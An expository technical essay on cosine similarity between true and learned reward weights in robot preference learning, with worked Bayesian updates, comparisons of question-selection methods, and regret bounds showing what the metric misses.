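# Cosine similarity as a measure of reward recovery in preference learning, and what it misses

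## How the measure is computed, from a simulated user's answers to a single number

Preference learning methods infer what a person values from the choices they make. In robotics, the person usually watches two ways of doing a task and picks the better one. From a series of these answers, the robot learns a reward function, a formula that scores every possible behaviour, and it can then plan behaviour that scores well. Choices appeal to roboticists because they are easier for people to provide than other kinds of information. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people do not reliably put a number on a robot's action, and that even experts have trouble demonstrating a task on a robot with many joints.

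Preference-learning methods are hard to test on real people because nobody has a person's reward function to compare with the learned one. Researchers therefore often use a simulated user, a program that answers according to a reward function the experimenter chose. The experimenter then compares the learned function with the chosen one, commonly by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

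### Features, weights and noisy answers

A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, such as a robot arm's path from the shelf to the table. The learner describes each trajectory by a few measured properties, called features. APReL's *Example*, the tutorial of a Python library for preference learning, uses a toy car that has to roll backwards to gain speed before it can climb a hill. The three features are the car's lowest position, its highest position and its average speed. The tutorial's code subtracts a typical value from each feature and divides by its usual spread. Each weight applies to a feature in particular units, so changing the units changes the weights and the angle between two sets of weights.

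The reward of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature values and w is the list of reward weights, which set how much each feature counts and in which direction. The linear form is largely a convenience. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh), the paper that presents the library, describes it as a common assumption that keeps the later calculations tractable. The learner is given the features from the start, usually by a domain expert, so it only has to estimate w.

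To learn from answers, the method also needs an assumption about how answers come about. Suppose the user sees trajectories A and B, and write ψ for the difference φ(A) − φ(B). A perfectly consistent user picks A whenever w·ψ is above zero. People waver, though, especially when two options are close, and so the learner works with a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ))

This choice model is called the Bradley-Terry model, and robotics papers also call it the Boltzmann or softmax model. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the answers follow the reward. At β = 0, the user picks at random. If A beats B by one unit of reward, a user with β = 1 picks A 73 percent of the time and a user with β = 5 picks it 99 percent of the time. Bıyık and Sadigh leave β out of their formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive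 Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık keeps β and extends the model to questions with more than two options, where the probability of picking an option is exp(βR) for that option divided by the sum of exp(βR) over all options.

The two-option formula is logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs, as the lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* note. The softmax form is also the default model of noisy choice in reinforcement learning, according to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026). Elsewhere in his thesis, Bıyık uses a different model, which assumes bell-shaped noise on the difference in reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) instead models a user who moves a slider to show how strongly they prefer one option.

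A simulated user is the choice model plus a random number generator. The program uses the true weights, w*, to compute the probability of A, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and answers A if the number falls below that probability. The learner uses the same formula to compute how probable each candidate w would have made the observed answer. In the plain version of the test, the learner's assumptions about the user are therefore correct, and it only has to estimate the weights.

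### One update by hand

The learner keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible weights. Each answer changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | question, w) × old belief in w

The sign ∝ means that the products still need dividing by their sum, so that the new belief adds up to 1.

Suppose a driving task has two features, speed and distance to the nearest car, and the learner considers only three weight vectors, each of length 1. The vector (1, 0) represents caring only about speed, (0, 1) only about distance, and (0.6, 0.8) about both. The learner initially gives each vector a probability of 1/3. The simulated user's true weights are (0, 1), and β is 1. In the first question, trajectory A is one unit slower than B and stays two units farther from the nearest car, so ψ = (−1, 2). A's reward is 2 higher under the true weights, so the simulated user has a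 0.881 probability of picking A, and in this example it does.

| Candidate w | Old belief | w·ψ | P(A over B) | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.333 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.143 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.333 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 0.389 |
| (0, 1) | 0.333 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.294 | 0.468 |

The pure speed-lover drops from a third to a seventh. The other two candidates both favour A, so the answer separates them only weakly.

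The learner takes a single vector from the belief, usually the mean, as the estimated weights ŵ. Here the mean is 0.143 × (1, 0) + 0.389 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.468 × (0, 1), or about (0.376, 0.779), which doesn't match any of the three candidates. Its cosine with the true weights is 0.901, up from 0.747 before the answer, when the mean was (0.533, 0.600).

The simulated user had a 12 percent chance of picking B, which would have lowered the cosine to 0.351. Early in a run, then, a single unlucky answer can lower the cosine more than a typical answer raises it. If the user were asked the same question again and picked A again, the cosine would rise from 0.901 to 0.951. This form of Bayes' rule counts the repeated answer as new evidence because it assumes that answers are independent given the weights. Bıyık states this assumption explicitly in the thesis, and it holds for a simulated user by construction.

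Real experiments allow every weight vector within some range, which is too many to list in a table. Bıyık and Sadigh instead draw 1,000 samples from the belief with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their probability, and ŵ is approximately the average of the samples. To save time, they also replace the logistic function with a cruder one that gives a likelihood of 1 to a weight vector that agrees with the answer and exp(−|w·ψ|) to one that disagrees. In the driving example, this would leave the two vectors that favour A tied, and the cosine would be 0.88 instead of 0.90. The difference is small in this case, but it means that a published curve depends on numerical choices as well as on the learning method.

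### From one run to a published curve

The score itself is one line:

cos(w*, ŵ) = w*·ŵ / (|w*| |ŵ|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results. The denominator divides by their lengths. Around this line sits the whole experiment:

1. Draw true weights w* at random and hide them from the learner.
2. Choose a question, either at random or by a rule that looks for an informative one.
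3. Simulate the answer from w* and the choice model.
4. Update the belief and take its mean, ŵ.
5. Compute the cosine, record it, and return to step 2 until the questions run out.
6. Start again with new true weights, and average the recorded curves over all the simulated users.

Most of the research effort goes into step 2. For example, Bıyık and Sadigh used the cosine to compare a method that picks questions ten at a time with one that picks them one at a time and with random questions. For one of the test environments in his thesis, Bıyık averaged the cosine over ten runs, each with its own randomly drawn w*. The plots show the mean cosine rising towards 1 as answers accumulate or as time passes.

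The left end of such a plot can mostly be ignored. Before the first answer, the belief usually weights all directions equally, so its mean is close to zero and the direction of ŵ depends on random sampling. (If the mean were exactly zero, the formula would be undefined.) The APReL tutorial prints an estimate at this stage and notes that it is not meaningful. At the right end, a gain of 0.04 can mean that the error in direction has more than halved, because a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees and a cosine of 0.99 to about 8 degrees.

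Robotics papers call the score "alignment". Bıyık and Sadigh use the term "alignment metric" and credit the score to *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Wilde and colleagues define "Alignment" as the cosine similarity of the two weight vectors, and use it alongside a measure of how good the robot's resulting behaviour is. The word has a much broader use, in which a system is aligned if it does what people intend. Bıyık and colleagues also use it that way when they write of robots that act in alignment with what their user wants.

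A cosine of 1 means only that the learner found the right proportions among the weights on features that someone chose in advance. The simulated user's taste is a weighted sum of exactly those features. If the people who will live with the robot dislike its noise but noise isn't one of the features, the score won't reflect the omission, because the simulated user's true weights, w*, have no entry for noise either.

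### Why the length of the weights drops out

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the direction of each vector in the score. For rankings this loses nothing. Multiply all the weights by 3 and every reward triples, so the better of any two trajectories is still the better one. Bıyık and Sadigh make the same observation: w and cw lead to the same preferences for any positive c. (A negative c turns every preference round, and the cosine duly becomes −1.)

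A second reason comes from the choice model, where the weights appear only in the product β w·ψ, so doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β. For any question, a user with weights (0, 2) and β = 1 is exactly as likely to give each answer as a user with weights (0, 1) and β = 2. The experimenter could not tell them apart with any number of questions, and so has to fix the scale of the weights by convention. Bıyık and Sadigh do this by allowing only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

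Once β is fixed, however, a longer weight vector describes a user who answers more consistently, and the cosine ignores this difference. Suppose the true weights are (0, 1), β is 1, and a learner estimates the weights as (0, 0.1). The cosine is 1, its maximum, but on the driving question above, the user picks A 88 percent of the time, while the learner predicts 55 percent. This error doesn't matter for a robot that only needs to find the highest-scoring trajectory, since the ranking is right, but it does matter for predicting how often the user will choose each option.

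### The cosine of the mean and the mean cosine

Taking the mean of the belief before computing the cosine also discards information, and this loss is easier to overlook. An experimenter could work in the other order: compute the cosine between w* and every weight vector in the belief, then average those cosines. For weight vectors of length 1 the two results stand in a simple relation:

mean cosine over the belief = |ŵ| × cos(w*, ŵ)

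Averaging the candidates' dot products with a fixed vector gives the same result as averaging the candidates first and then taking the dot product. In the driving example, ŵ has length 0.865 and its cosine with (0, 1) is 0.901, so the dot product is 0.865 × 0.901 = 0.779. The three candidates' own cosines with (0, 1) are 0, 0.8 and 1, and their average, weighted by the new beliefs, is also 0.779.

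The length of ŵ measures how far the belief has narrowed. If all the belief is on one direction, the mean has length 1 and the two scores are equal. If the belief is spread out, the vectors partly cancel and the mean is shorter. For example, suppose the belief is split evenly between two directions, one 60 degrees to the left of w* and one 60 degrees to the right. Their mean points exactly along w* and has length 0.5. The usual score, the cosine of the mean, is therefore a perfect 1 even though the belief gives w* no probability, while the mean cosine is 0.5.

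Such a lopsided case is unlikely in the standard set-up. With linear rewards, Bradley-Terry answers and a uniform starting belief over all vectors of length 1 or less, the belief has a single peak and cannot split into two separate clusters. But a broad peak has the same effect. Suppose there are two features, all directions are equally likely at first, and the user gives one answer without noise. The answer rules out half the circle of directions and leaves the rest equally likely, so ŵ points along ψ, the feature difference in the question. If w* also points along ψ, the cosine of the mean is 1 after a single answer, while the mean cosine is 0.64. Averaging over many simulated users removes the effect of this chance alignment, but the cosine of the mean still averages 0.64, compared with 0.41 for the mean cosine.

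Bıyık and Sadigh compute the cosine of the mean, as do Wilde and colleagues, whose algorithm returns the expected weights. This cosine ignores the spread of the belief, and software can remove that information even earlier by rescaling the mean. After ten answers from a real person, the APReL tutorial prints the belief's mean as roughly (−0.285, 0.729, 0.622), a vector of length 1. The mean of differing vectors no longer than 1 is always shorter than 1, so the library has evidently rescaled it. Rescaling removes the mean's original length, the one number that would show how sure the learner was.

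Wilde and colleagues consider the whole belief only in their theoretical comparison of slider answers with plain choices. There they define a worst-case error as 1 minus the score for the worst weight vector the robot could still pick, discounted by that vector's probability. If answers have no noise, this is the largest error among the vectors that the answers have not ruled out. In the half-circle example, some of those vectors are at right angles to w*, so the worst-case error is 1 even though the cosine of the mean is also 1.

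## Simulation studies that report the cosine

Roboticists began using the cosine to compare rules for choosing which questions to ask people. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and people have limited patience, so a good rule makes it possible to learn the weights from few answers. Sadigh and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2017 and tested it on a simulated driver. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method and the test at length in a chapter with the same title as the paper.

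### Asking the question with the least predictable answer

The driving task has two cars on a road, and the learner tries to find out how the user wants one of them to drive. The task's five features cover the road's edges, the lane, the speed, the heading and the distance to the other car. For each question, the algorithm first sets the starting positions and the other car's moves, then generates two ways for the user's car to drive in that scenario.

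The rule for choosing the question is called volume removal. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by the probability of the observed answer, which is always below 1. If the learner skips the rescaling afterwards, the belief adds up to less than before, and the missing amount is the volume that the answer removed. The algorithm computes this loss for both possible answers and looks for the question whose smaller loss is as large as possible:

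max over questions of min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

E is the average over the current belief. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term is the learner's probability that the user will pick B, and the second is its probability that the user will pick A. The algorithm therefore selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict from that belief.

Sadigh proves that this one-step-at-a-time rule removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible plan if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, it needs at most about three times as many questions to remove 95 percent as much volume. The proof assumes that users answer according to the choice model, and it ignores errors from sampling and optimisation. The bound is on volume and doesn't show how close the estimated weights come to the true ones, which Sadigh measured using a simulated user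 and the cosine.

The simulated user judged every pair of trajectories by the true reward. Sadigh compared the algorithm with two alternatives. One drew a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief, and showed the best trajectory for each. The other applied volume removal to a fixed set of sampled questions instead of composing new ones. The full algorithm came closer to the true weights than either alternative (t(1999) = 122.4 against the first and 35.4 against the second).

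Those t values show that the lead was consistent, but not how large it was. They may also overstate the certainty, because the 2,000 pairs of values in each test may not be independent. Each run had 200 questions, so the pairs seem likely to be successive points on a smaller number of learning curves.

In another comparison, Sadigh let the algorithms pick feature differences directly, without having to find trajectories that a car could drive. Choosing questions actively still helped, but composing them from scratch no longer beat searching a fixed set. The advantage of composing questions therefore came from the difficulty of finding drivable trajectories.

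The user study had no true weights to compare with the learned ones, so it could not measure a cosine. Participants each answered ten questions, then rated the driving from their learned weights, from slightly altered weights and from heavily altered ones. They preferred the driving from the learned weights. But most participants had very similar learned weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator. She concludes that the study does not yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car.

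### Two scores under one name

Sadigh's formula is the mean cosine over the belief, which the dissertation calls a measure of convergence. A year later, Bıyık and Sadigh cited the 2017 paper for their score but used the cosine of the belief's mean. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) cited the same source and again averaged the cosine, this time over 100 samples from the belief.

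Since the cosine of the mean is usually higher, a score of 0.9 in the 2018 paper is not equivalent to 0.9 in the 2019 paper, even if the task has the same name. Comparisons within one paper are safer because every strategy is scored with the same formula. The choice of formula can still matter there when one strategy narrows the belief faster than another without improving its centre.

### Fewer answers or less waiting

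Studies usually plot cosine similarity against the number of answers. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh also plotted it against computing time, and the ranking of the methods changed.

Composing one question at a time is slow because the algorithm must sample the belief and solve an optimisation problem before each question. On the driving task, this took 79 seconds per question, so a user who answers 100 questions would wait more than two hours. Bıyık and Sadigh instead had the algorithm choose ten questions at once from 500,000 trajectory pairs sampled in advance, which cut the average to between five and six seconds. On a simulated swimmer, the time per question fell from 189 seconds to about 4.

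Choosing the ten questions with the least predictable answers all at once tends to produce a batch of similar questions, so the later answers add little. The best-performing method, successive elimination, starts with the 200 questions whose answers are least predictable, finds the two most alike, drops the one with the more predictable answer, and repeats until ten remain.

Bıyık and Sadigh ran ten repetitions of an artificial task in which the controls were the features themselves. For a given number of answers, the one-at-a-time method had the highest cosine, followed by successive elimination, and random questions had the lowest. Successive elimination was significantly better than taking the top ten, but its lead over the next-best batch method was not statistically significant.

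The one-at-a-time method did poorly on two of the more realistic tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball into a basket, even when the methods were compared at the same number of answers. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser got stuck on mediocre questions. If so, the curves for those tasks compare two implementations, including their numerical shortcuts, and a better optimiser could reverse the result without any change to the rule for choosing questions.

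Bıyık and Sadigh add that a score near 1 can be used to test for convergence, but only in simulation. When ten people answered 150 questions each on the driving and ball-tossing tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh had to judge convergence from the resulting behaviour. They considered the driving safe and sensible after 70 questions and saw reasonable convergence in the tossing after 100.

Cosine curves can also be used to estimate how many comparisons a method saves, by checking how many it and a baseline each need to reach the same cosine. Bıyık's 2022 thesis did this for a learner that begins with a demonstration of the task, which gives more initial probability to weights under which the demonstrated trajectory scores well. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner reached a cosine that took 30 comparisons without the demonstration on the driving task, 35 on the spacecraft task (LunarLander)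 and 20 on a reaching task for a robot arm (FetchReach). The demonstration therefore replaced roughly 20, 25 and 10 comparisons. Whether it is worth giving depends on how hard it is to give, which the cosine doesn't measure. Demonstrating a task with a seven-joint robot arm is harder than steering a simulated car with a keyboard.

### How the cosine exposed a flaw in volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the user the same trajectory twice. The question scores this high because the learner can't predict the answer at all, but the answer carries no information about the weights. According to their paper, the rule had worked in practice because the optimiser usually failed to find this best solution and returned a more useful question instead.

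As a replacement, Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the user's weights, which comes from the user's own indecision. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the user finds easy to give.

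The driving example from the previous section shows the difference. For its first question, the learner can either reuse the earlier one, which trades speed against distance, or show the same trajectory twice.

| | Earlier question | Same trajectory twice |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability of answer A | 0.627 | 0.500 |
| Smaller of the two volumes removed | 0.373 | 0.500 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.217 | 0 |
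| Mean cosine before the answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected mean cosine after the answer | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Volume removal rates the useless question above the informative one, and information gain does the reverse. The cosine is also higher under information gain, and it is an independent test because neither rule uses it to choose questions. If Bıyık and colleagues had scored each strategy by the volume it removed, choosing the useless question would have counted as a success.

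They compared the two rules on the artificial task, the driving task, the ball-tossing task and a task in which a simulated Fetch robot, an arm on a mobile base, reached among obstacles. They drew 100 sets of true weights at random. In all four tasks, the mean cosine rose faster with information gain than with the other rule. The simulated users also picked the trajectory with the lower true reward less often, and the difference was largest in the early questions.

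Some of the simulated users could also answer "About Equal". In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, a user gives this answer 46 percent of the time when two trajectories are equally good. The option helped volume removal because a pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the top score, but learning was still faster with information gain.

The same paper also uses the cosine to tune a rule for when to stop asking questions. The learner stops when the cost set for the best remaining question exceeds the information it is expected to bring. To set this cost, Bıyık and colleagues found the point at which each simulated user's cosine had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row, worked out the cost that would have ended the questions there, and averaged these costs over 100 users. This calibrates the rule to stop when learning has levelled off, whatever the value of the cosine.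 A learner that levels off at 0.7 meets the condition as well as one that levels off at 0.97.

The results with people agreed with the simulations. Fifteen participants used the driving and tossing simulators, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot. In each experiment, they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order and rated those chosen by information gain as easier. In the two simulators, they then compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights, and on average preferred the one learned through information gain, the strategy with the better cosine curve.

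### When the number of features changes the winner

*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, November 2024) complicates this result. It compares information gain with two methods based on an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. CMA-ES samples trajectories from a bell-shaped distribution over the features, asks the user to rank them, and shifts the distribution towards those that rank highly. The user therefore sees better and better options, but these options are often hard to tell apart. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, draws candidates from the same moving distribution and picks an informative set of them.

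For each method, Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users who each gave 30 rankings of four trajectories. The learner treats a ranking as a series of choices (the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two), so 30 rankings give it considerably more information than 30 two-way comparisons. After each ranking, they recorded the cosine between the estimated and true weights; the regret, which is the true reward lost by using the trajectory that is best under the estimated weights; and the "quality", which is the average true reward of the trajectories shown to the user. They summarised each curve by the area under it. For the cosine, this area is scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a method scores higher if it learns early, not only if it ends with a high cosine.

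| Method | Cosine, 8 features | 16 | 32 | Regret, 8 features | 16 | 32 | Quality, 8 features | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.848 | 0.606 | 0.374 | 0.331 | 1.243 | 2.115 | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.488 | 0.479 | 0.995 | 1.876 | 0.688 | 0.601 | 0.450 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 | 0.717 | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.759 | 1.453 | 0.746 | 0.673 | 0.527 |

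With 8 features, information gain has the best cosine and CMA-ES-IG the worst, although only 0.02 separates them. With 16 or 32 features, the order is reversed and the gaps are much wider. The 8-feature results also show a small disagreement between cosine and regret, because CMA-ES has a slightly higher cosine than CMA-ES-IG but also a higher regret.

Dennler and colleagues then asked 14 people to teach two real robots, an arm that hands over objects and a small social robot that expresses emotions through gestures. The feature spaces had four and six dimensions, so the 8-feature column is the nearest match. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), participants gave CMA-ES-IG an average rank of 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG ranked significantly higher than each of the other two, but they report no such difference between CMA-ES and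 information gain.

Information gain, the method with the best simulated cosine, thus came last with participants. They were ranking the experience of teaching, whereas the cosine describes only the learner's estimate, so the two results don't quite contradict each other. The quality columns suggest why information gain came last. The trajectories it offers have an average true reward of about zero from the first ranking to the last, so a user who has taught the robot well still sees poor suggestions. Participants also gave it the lowest average rating for how much the robot seemed to adapt to them.

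### Why researchers use the cosine

If one strategy's cosine curve lies above another's in these simulations, that strategy recovers the known weights with fewer answers, provided that users answer roughly as the learner assumes. Simulated users do not always fit the learner's assumptions exactly. On every task except the artificial one, Bıyık and Sadigh simulated users who never made mistakes, while the learner allowed for some.

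The cosine has advantages for this narrow question. Simulated answers cost almost nothing, so Dennler and colleagues could collect 9,000 rankings for each number of features, and repeat the comparison with ten different starting widths for the sampling distribution, before they paid 14 participants 10 dollars each. With so many runs, a researcher can detect differences between strategies that a user study with 14 participants would miss.

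Computing the cosine also doesn't require a planner, the software that searches for the best trajectory under given weights. Computing regret does, because it compares the best trajectory under the estimated weights with the best under the true ones. That search can be very slow for a robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch robot out of their final comparison of learned behaviours in 2019 for this reason, although they could still plot the cosine for it after every simulated answer.

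Regret also depends on the situation. On an empty road, a learner with a badly wrong weight for collisions may drive perfectly and have no regret. An experimenter who uses regret therefore has to choose a set of test situations, and the result depends on that choice. The cosine depends only on the two lists of weights, so the experimenter can compute a single number for the whole task after every answer.

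The cosine requires both rewards to be weighted sums of the same features. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) list reliance on such rigid models as a drawback of some existing methods. They model the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that doesn't produce a short list of feature weights to compare.

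The cosine can't be computed for real preference data, because the true weights are unknown. *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (2026), like the robotics studies, aims to learn from fewer questions, but it works with language models and tests its algorithm on real-world preference datasets. It measures success by the accuracy of the learned reward model for a given number of questions.

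## What an angle between weights implies about choices and behaviour

People who use a robot see what it does and whether it predicts their choices correctly, but they never see its weights. A cosine of 0.95 or 0.99 therefore matters to them only through its effect on those two things. Geometry alone determines part of that effect.

### How many choices the learner gets wrong

A user who answers without noise picks A if w*·ψ is positive, where ψ is again the feature difference between the two trajectories. The learner predicts A if ŵ·ψ is positive, so its prediction is wrong when the two signs differ.

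Only the part of ψ that lies in the plane through w* and ŵ affects these signs, because the rest is at right angles to both vectors. Within that plane, ψ can point anywhere around a full circle. The user's answer flips where ψ crosses the line perpendicular to w*, and the prediction flips where ψ crosses the line perpendicular to ŵ. The two lines meet at θ, the angle between w* and ŵ, and they enclose two opposite wedges of θ degrees each in which the answer and the prediction differ. If feature differences point in every direction equally often, then

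share of wrong predictions = 2θ / 360° = θ / 180°

or θ/π with the angle in radians. At a cosine of 0.95, the learner gets about 10 percent of the pairs wrong. At 0.99, it gets 4.5 percent wrong, and at 0, half of them.

The wrong predictions occur on pairs of trajectories that the user finds almost equally good, because ψ is nearly perpendicular to w* inside the wedges. At a cosine of 0.95, the average gap in true reward is about a quarter as large for mispredicted pairs as for all pairs, and at 0.99 it is about a ninth as large. A robot that used ŵ to choose between the two trajectories in random pairs would therefore lose only 2.5 percent of the average gap at 0.95.

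The same geometry explains why learning from random questions slows down. Wilde and colleagues describe a noiseless answer as a cut through the space of weights that leaves w* on one side. At a cosine of 0.99, only one random question in 22 separates w* from ŵ, so the other 21 answers match what the learner already predicts. A noisy user is also least reliable on the question that would correct the learner.

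Real feature differences don't point in every direction equally often, so the formula's error can be large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, measured the angle and the share of disagreements in a simulation with language models. They prompted a model with the survey answers of 200 real people, one person at a time, and recorded how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another. They then fitted a weight vector to each simulated person's preferences, using 2,880 features from the last hidden layer of a language model. They treated the average of the 200 vectors as the true weights.

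The standard method, which fits one reward to everybody's pooled choices, ended 63 degrees from this average. At that angle, the formula predicts disagreement on 35 percent of pairs, but Aouad and colleagues found about 13 percent across 43,834 pairs. Their own method ended at 41 degrees, where the formula predicts 23 percent, but they found just under 8 percent. Disagreements were less frequent at the smaller angle, but the formula's predictions were almost three times the measured rates in both cases.

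### How much reward the robot can lose

A robot that plans with ŵ doesn't choose between random pairs. It searches all the available trajectories for the one with the highest estimated reward. Let ξ* be the best available trajectory under w*, let ξ̂ be the best under ŵ, and let ψ now be φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂). The regret is w*·ψ, the true reward that the robot loses by choosing ξ̂. For angles under 90 degrees, it has a simple upper limit:

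1. Split w* into a part along ŵ, of length |w*| cos θ, and a part at right angles to ŵ, of length |w*| sin θ.
2. The part along ŵ adds nothing to the regret. Since ξ̂ is the best trajectory under ŵ, ŵ·ψ is zero or negative, and so is this part's contribution.
3. The part at right angles adds at most its own length times the length of ψ.
4. The length of ψ is at most D, the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two available trajectories.

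Together, these steps give

regret ≤ |w*| · D · sin θ

When the cosine is close to 1, the sine is roughly √(2(1 − cos θ)), so halving the limit on regret requires bringing the cosine to a quarter of its distance from 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 1 percent of |w*|·D, the learner needs a cosine of 0.99995.

| Cosine | Angle | Wrong predictions, if feature differences point everywhere equally | Upper limit on regret, as a share of \|w*\|·D | Regret if the available feature vectors fill a ball |
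|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 14.4% | 0.436 | 0.050 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10.1% | 0.312 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% | 0.141 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.4% | 0.045 | 0.0005 |

The last column, also a share of |w*|·D, shows how much regret depends on which trajectories are available. If their feature vectors fill a ball, a small error in ŵ moves the chosen trajectory a short way along the ball's surface, where the true reward is nearly flat around its maximum. The regret is then (1 − cos θ)/2, which at a cosine of 0.99 is 28 times smaller than the upper limit.

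Robots rarely have such smooth options. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) describe a robot that has to pass an obstacle. Over a range of weights, the planner returns the same path, the tightest one around the longer side. Once the weight on path length is high enough, it switches to the other side. An error in the estimated weights has no effect if it stays within the range, but even a tiny error can make the path much worse if it crosses the switching point. They also show that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. For a user with weights (0.5, 0.5), the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In their navigation example, the first estimate produces the better path to one goal and the second to another.

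Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a closely related result for policies, which are rules that tell an agent what to do in each state. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and a reward function by one number for each combination of state and action. The expected reward is the product of the two lists, just as it is for weights and features. Suppose policy B beats policy A under a learned reward R₁. Some reward function within an angle θ of R₁ reverses this ranking if and only if

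(B's lead under R₁) / (distance between A and B) < sin θ · |R₁|

A larger lead is therefore safe whichever reward within that angle is the true one. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training an agent: they stop once the next improvement in learned reward per unit of distance falls below the threshold. In their simulated tasks, this rule always prevented the true reward from rising and then falling during training, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires the experimenter to supply an upper limit on θ.

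### A high cosine and an unlimited loss

Wilde and Alonso-Mora state a theorem that seems to contradict the limit on regret. They write that for any cosine below 1, however close to 1, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the chosen one is unbounded. Their proof is in a supplement, but a short construction also gives the result.

The true weights w* = (1, 0) and learned weights ŵ = (0.999, 0.045) have a cosine of 0.999, but they can still rank two trajectories differently. Suppose the robot has only two trajectories, A and B, and A's features minus B's are ψ = (0.04, −1). A's true reward is 0.04 higher, but the learned weights put B ahead by 0.005. If the feature difference is 100 times larger, the learner still picks B and the regret is 4. If it is 10,000 times larger, the regret is 400. The same construction works for any two weight vectors that point in different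 directions, because there is always some ψ whose dot products with the two vectors have opposite signs.

The regret grows in this example only because D grows. For a fixed w* and a fixed limit D on feature differences, the regret cannot exceed |w*|·D·sin θ, so the theorem depends on tasks whose feature differences have no limit. The total length of a path can grow without limit as the robot works in larger buildings, but the motor limits the robot's average speed. A finite D is one property that allows a tighter bound, though Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they did not work out which properties of the features would do so.

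Even with a finite D, the robot's regret can be as large as the options allow. In the first version of the example, the regret is only 0.04, but the robot picks the worse of the only two options, A and B. The limit on regret is relative to |w*|·D, which can be far larger than the difference between the best and worst true rewards available. If the available trajectories hardly differ in what the user cares about, a small error in the weights can decide the choice.

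Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem by removing every part of the two rewards that no policy can affect before they measure the angle. With just A and B available, only the direction ψ matters, and w* and ŵ point in opposite directions along it, so the angle is 180 degrees instead of 2.6. They prove that the angle measured this way is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Unlike with the ordinary cosine, an experimenter has to know which behaviour the task allows to compute it.

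### The same rewards in different units

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup. One feature is the smoothness of the movement, from 0 to 1, and the other is the cup's clearance above the table, from 0 to 10 millimetres. The user's weights are (1, 0.1), and the learner's estimate is (1, −0.1). The estimated clearance weight has the wrong sign, but the cosine similarity is 0.98.

Measuring clearance in centimetres instead makes its values ten times smaller, so its weights must be ten times larger to give the same rewards. The two weight vectors are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. Every trajectory keeps the same true and estimated rewards, and the robot behaves exactly as before.

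The example generalises to any two weight vectors that agree in sign on one feature and disagree on another. Changing the features' units can give such a pair any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Enlarging the weights on the first feature moves the cosine towards 1, and enlarging those on the second moves it towards −1.

The limit on regret is the same in either unit here. In millimetres, sin θ is only 0.198, but D is about 10.05 because clearance can differ by 10. In centimetres, sin θ is 1 and D is 1.41. The limit, |w*| D sin θ, is 2 in both cases. Regret can reach 2 if the arm has only two options, one with no smoothness and no clearance and one with the maximum of both. The user values the first at 0 and the second at 2, but the learned weights score both at 0, so the learner could pick either. A high cosine therefore guarantees little about regret unless D is known in the same units.

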